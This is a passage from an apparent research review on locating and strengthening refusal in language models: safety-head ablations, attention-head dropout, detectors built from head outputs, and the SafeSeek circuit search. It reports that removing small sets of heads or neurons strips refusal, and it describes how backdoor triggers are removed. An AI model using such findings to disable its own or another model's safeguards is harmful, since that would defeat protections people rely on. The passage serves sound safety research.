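| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat, Vicuna-7b | Change in output or activations after removal | Every other head, one at a time | Small losses on five tests |
| Zheng, Zhao and colleagues | Vision-language models | Accuracy of a probe with very few examples | 32 random heads | Little change on one general test |
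| Yin, Leong and colleagues | Reasoning models | Push towards compliance, according to a probe | None in the main results | Risk of broken text if too many heads go |
| Yin, Han and Li | Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B | Change under successful jailbreaks | Equal numbers of random heads | Sample responses only |
| Huang, Zhang and colleagues | Llama and Qwen models | Output along the refusal direction | None in the main results | Incoherent text after about 200 removals |

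By contrast, *Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) removed up to twenty heads chosen because they attended to the safety prompt, and refusal barely changed. Attention to safety instructions is only weak evidence that a head matters to refusal.

Refusal can also have more than one source. Zhou and colleagues left out safety prompts to study refusals that come from the model's own parameters. In a separate test, they gave two base models with no safety training a prompt that asked for safe behaviour and included example answers, and the models complied with almost no harmful requests. A head could therefore be important to refusals that come from training but not to those that come from a prompt, or the reverse.

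The removal results don't directly contradict one another, because they involve different heads, models, kinds of removal and sources of refusal. A fair comparison would take the heads selected by each rule in one model, remove them all in the same way, and count harmful responses with the same judge.

### Defences built on these findings

#### Spreading safety over more heads

If refusal depends on a few heads, an attack only needs to disrupt those heads. Huang and colleagues tried to remove this weakness with a training method called attention head dropout. They collected a model's own responses to 256 harmful instructions, then trained the model to reproduce them while switching off a random half of its heads at each step. They left every head on for harmless requests. The model therefore had to learn to refuse with many different combinations of heads.

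After this training, harmful responses increased much more slowly as the researchers removed heads. The models also resisted jailbreaks much better. Under one strong attack, harmful responses fell from 71% to 0% in Llama-2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen-2. General abilities changed little, and Llama-3's score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 65.0% to 63.8%. Refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous stayed about the same, but they were already common. Llama-2 refused 79% of these requests before training and 81% after.

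Comparisons with the original models can't show how much of the benefit came from spreading safety over more heads, because the new models also received extra safety training. The comparisons lack control models given the same training with every head left on. Those models might have changed very little, since they would only have been trained on their own responses, but this would be easy to check.

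Successful dropout training would also make removal experiments less informative, because it deliberately builds in the redundancy that hides a single head's contribution.

#### From scaling heads down to choosing training data

Yin, Leong and colleagues considered scaling down the heads that suppress refusal as a possible defence. They decided against relying on it because each head may serve other tasks, the rest of the model can compensate for the change, and existing software doesn't support it. Instead they used the probe to choose training examples. For each harmful prompt, they measured how far the refusal score fell from its peak during the thinking to its value at the end, and trained the model on the prompts with the largest drops.

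Training on 700 of about 40,000 examples reduced harmful responses on one benchmark from 32.0% to 5.0% in one model and from 31.2% to 3.0% in another. Training on the full set reduced them to 2.5% and 1.0%, but lowered general knowledge slightly more. The researchers compared their selection with two other filters that each kept thousands of examples. A random sample of 700 would have been a more useful comparison, because a small amount of safety training may be enough whichever examples it uses. The method also relies only on the drop in the probe's score, not on the heads the researchers had located.

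#### Reading the heads

Other researchers leave the heads unchanged and build detectors from their outputs, not their attention weights. Zheng, Zhao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of their safety heads just before the model generated its first token. The classifier reduced the success rate of attacks from over 80% to between 1% and 5%, and generalized to attacks and datasets outside its training data.

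Yin, Han and Li built a detector from a wider set of components that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests. Its average F1 score, which penalizes both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.888 with Llama-3-8B and 0.752 with Llama-2-7B. WildGuard, a model trained specifically to detect harmful content, scored 0.880. Half the requests in the test sets were harmful. In ordinary use far fewer would be, so a much larger share of alarms would be false.

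With Gemma-2B, the same detector scored 0.976 on a benchmark where the model's own refusals scored 0.270. The model's internal state contained information about harm that its behaviour mostly did not reflect. This is a reason to doubt that a component determines whether the model refuses just because harm can be detected from it.

### SafeSeek's circuits

Yu and colleagues argue that safety depends on combinations of components, so a search should consider heads and neurons together. SafeSeek gives each unit *u* a switch, $m_u$, and adjusts all the switches by gradient descent. In its general form, the method minimises

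$$\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{full}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{masked}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)\Bigr]+\lambda\sum_u |m_u|$$

The first term keeps the reduced model's output close to that of the full model, and the second favours switching units off. Each switch is fully on or off when the model runs, but the gradient treats it as continuous. To apply the method to safety, the researchers train two sets of switches together. One should leave a small circuit that refuses, and the other should leave a large remainder that keeps the model's general abilities but no longer refuses.

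The method worked well against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a trigger phrase. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, removing 0.42% of neurons reduced the trigger's success on new data from 100% to 0.4%, while accuracy on school maths problems fell from 72.5% to 72.0%. The method worked less well against a backdoor that made the model mislabel news articles. On articles from a different source, the trigger still worked 30% of the time.

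For ordinary refusal, removing 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons raised compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 96.9%. On a separate benchmark of harmful tasks, compliance rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 69.7% to 64.2%, so the circuit wasn't completely separate from general ability. Removing a random set of the same size would show how much of that loss comes simply from removing that many units.

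Yu and colleagues also claim that a tiny circuit is enough to carry out refusal, because harmful compliance was 0.0% when they kept only 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons. But a model that has lost nearly all its parts may write nothing harmful because it can't write anything coherent. Yu and colleagues make this point about another of their experiments, where the attack rate was low because the model had collapsed. The share of proper refusals would be much better evidence. The circuit they kept also can't be the one they removed, since the percentages differ.

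The result also depends on which units the search can select. The table lists the circuits SafeSeek found for refusal in the same model and the effects of removing each one.

| Units allowed | Size of circuit | Compliance, similar requests | Compliance, new benchmark | Knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and neurons | 3.03% of heads, 0.79% of neurons | 96.9% | 81.5% | 64.2% |
| Heads only | 8.89% of heads | 60.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
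| Neurons only | 0.32% of neurons | 96.1% | 96.6% | 64.2% |

Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the method is robust. It also shows that heads weren't needed to remove refusal. Neurons alone did at least as well on new requests as heads and neurons together, while heads alone did worse on every measure and required about 91 of the model's 1,024 heads. Someone who searched only heads would have reported a set of safety heads and missed a small set of neurons that had more effect.

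### Does location show where to edit?

An older dispute over where models recall facts raised the same problem. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find the layers where a model recalls a fact, and then edited those layers to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results didn't indicate which layer was best to edit. Hase and colleagues still saw some use in tracing, because it had pointed to the last token of a fact's subject, and one editing method worked better there than at other tokens. But they thought that tracing and editing may answer different questions. If so, a successful edit is no further evidence that the tracing was right.

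The components of a transformer add their outputs to a shared residual stream, so one component can make up for a signal that another has lost. Suppose a model refuses whenever the total refusal signal in this stream exceeds 1. One head normally supplies 2, and a jailbreak cuts this to 0. Repairing that head would restore refusal, but so would training any other head or MLP to supply 2. Tracing would correctly identify the head that the jailbreak suppressed, yet a developer could fix the problem in many other places, some of which might have fewer side effects.

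Later work on refusal is mostly consistent with this. SafeSeek found different sets of units whose removal had similar effects. The two attribution methods selected rows that barely overlapped, yet removing either set also had similar effects. Huang and colleagues located their heads mainly in the middle and later layers but applied dropout to every layer, because they worried that targeting particular layers would suit only one model. Yin, Leong and colleagues located suppressing heads and then retrained the model without targeting them.

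SafeSeek provides the most direct test of whether knowing a circuit's location helps with training. Yu and colleagues removed a backdoor by training only the circuit they had found, which meant changing about 1% of the parameters. Standard fine-tuning, which doesn't require finding a circuit, worked about as well.

Knowing where a behaviour is located may be more useful for protecting it than for changing it. Training a model to be more helpful often weakens its refusals. After standard fine-tuning for helpfulness, the share of harmless responses on one benchmark fell from 95.0% to 89.3%, but only to about 94.0% with SafeSeek's method. The paper describes the method in one place as training only the safety circuit and in another as leaving the circuit out, so it isn't clear what preserved the refusals. Changing fewer parameters could also have preserved them, regardless of which ones were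 changed. Training an equally small random set of parameters would show whether the location mattered.
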